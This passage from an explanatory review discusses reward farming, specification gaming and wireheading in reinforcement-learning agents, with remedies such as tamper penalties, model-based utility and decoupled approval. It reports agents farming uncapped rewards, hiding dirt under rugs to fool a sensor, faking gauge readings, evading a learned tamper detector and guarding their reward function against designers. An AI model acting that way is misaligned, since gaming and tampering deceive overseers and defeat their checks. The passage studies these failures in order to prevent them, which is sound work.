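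Agents have much more reason to farm a reward that has no cap. When Metoyer gave a constant bonus for each event, with normalisation off, all 20 agents farmed it, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. None of the agents with homeostatic rewards farmed in that setting.

Several of Metoyer's predictions about farming failed. One was based on the hypothesis that agents get stuck farming because they start before they discover the goal. Starting some early episodes in the goal room was therefore expected to reduce the number of farmers to 4 or fewer out of 20, but 10 farmed, compared with 9 without this help. Metoyer also predicted that 12 of 20 agents would farm in KeyCorridor at the fastest growth rate. Many picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but none were still farming at the end.

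An agent that farms reward by repeatedly picking up a key does pick it up each time, so the reward function measures the right event but rewards it too often. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, argue that exploiting a badly specified reward and tampering with its measurement need different solutions. A designer can address exploitation with a better reward function, such as one that rewards only the first pick-up, but addressing tampering requires an agent that cannot control its reward signal.

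Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) use the term "wireheading" differently from Everitt and colleagues. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they added a "drug" fruit to the game Snake that gives more reward than ordinary food but makes the snake longer and harder to steer. They call pursuing this fruit wireheading. Under Everitt and colleagues' definitions it is gaming, because the snake really eats the fruit and receives the reward the designers assigned to it.

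### Remedies and what they assume

A penalty for tampering works only if the designer knows which actions count as tampering and can detect them. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot whose sensor counted the squares that did not look dirty. The robot covered dirt with rugs and put none in the bin. When Osei penalised covering dirt and failing to deliver dirt it had picked up, the robot stopped using rugs and binned two of the four pieces. But Osei designed the grid and could list every exploit in it. The penalties were also not enough by themselves: in an earlier version, the robot relapsed once demonstrations of honest cleaning had dropped out of its memory. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a network to detect tampering, and their agent learned to evade it.

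Another remedy is to correct the reward when the real effect becomes known, as the brain may do when a sham drink brings no water. Suppose the reset button hides the agent's needs for ten steps, after which their true values return. A press still gives a reward of 0.75, but the later loss, discounted by 0.99 per step, is 0.75 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.68, so the agent gains only 0.07. But if it can press again before the true values return, it can postpone the loss forever. The correction therefore has to come from a measurement the agent cannot reset.

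The agent's own beliefs could provide such a measurement. Bill Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent should compute its goal from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. A robot that remembers covering its gauge would still believe its battery was low, so its drive would stay at 16. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and that the agent's observations must sometimes reveal the truth. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the model has to be accurate but replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

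A designer can protect the set point and the drive function by having the agent judge every future with its present reward function. If the robot considers lowering its target from 10 to 6, a charge of 6 is still four units short under its present function, so the change gains it nothing. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of this approach. In one, the agent takes into account how a new reward function would change its later actions, which gives it a reason to protect the old one, even from its designer. In the other, the agent plans as if its reward function will never change, so it has no reason to alter or protect it. The second seems better for a robot whose owner may want to adjust its targets, but neither version prevents the robot from faking the gauge reading.

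The most direct remedy is to prevent the agent from overwriting its needs. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable, because an agent may find ways around it. Isolation also protects the set point better than the sensor reading. A robot that cannot change its temperature target may still be able to hold a heater against its thermometer.

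In Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval method, the agent performs one action at each step but asks a supervisor to rate another, chosen independently. If the performed action corrupts the rating, the corruption does not favour the action being rated over others. In a simulated apple-collecting task, agents using one version of the method tampered in 6 per cent of episodes, compared with 78 per cent for standard reinforcement learning. The method assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally and that the supervisor can judge long-term consequences. It also replaces the homeostatic reward with the supervisor's judgement.

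A designer who wants to keep that reward could make the needs matter to the agent's other goals by giving it a vulnerable body like those in Yoshida and Man's simulations. Metoyer's agents could ignore their needs without becoming slower or weaker. Suppose the button cleared only the readings, while a second, hidden set of needs slowed the agent down as those needs grew. An agent that pressed the button instead of relieving its real needs would then reach the task reward later. This would give it a stronger reason to relieve those needs, but it would still have to learn through PPO that pressing the button leads to slower walking many steps later.
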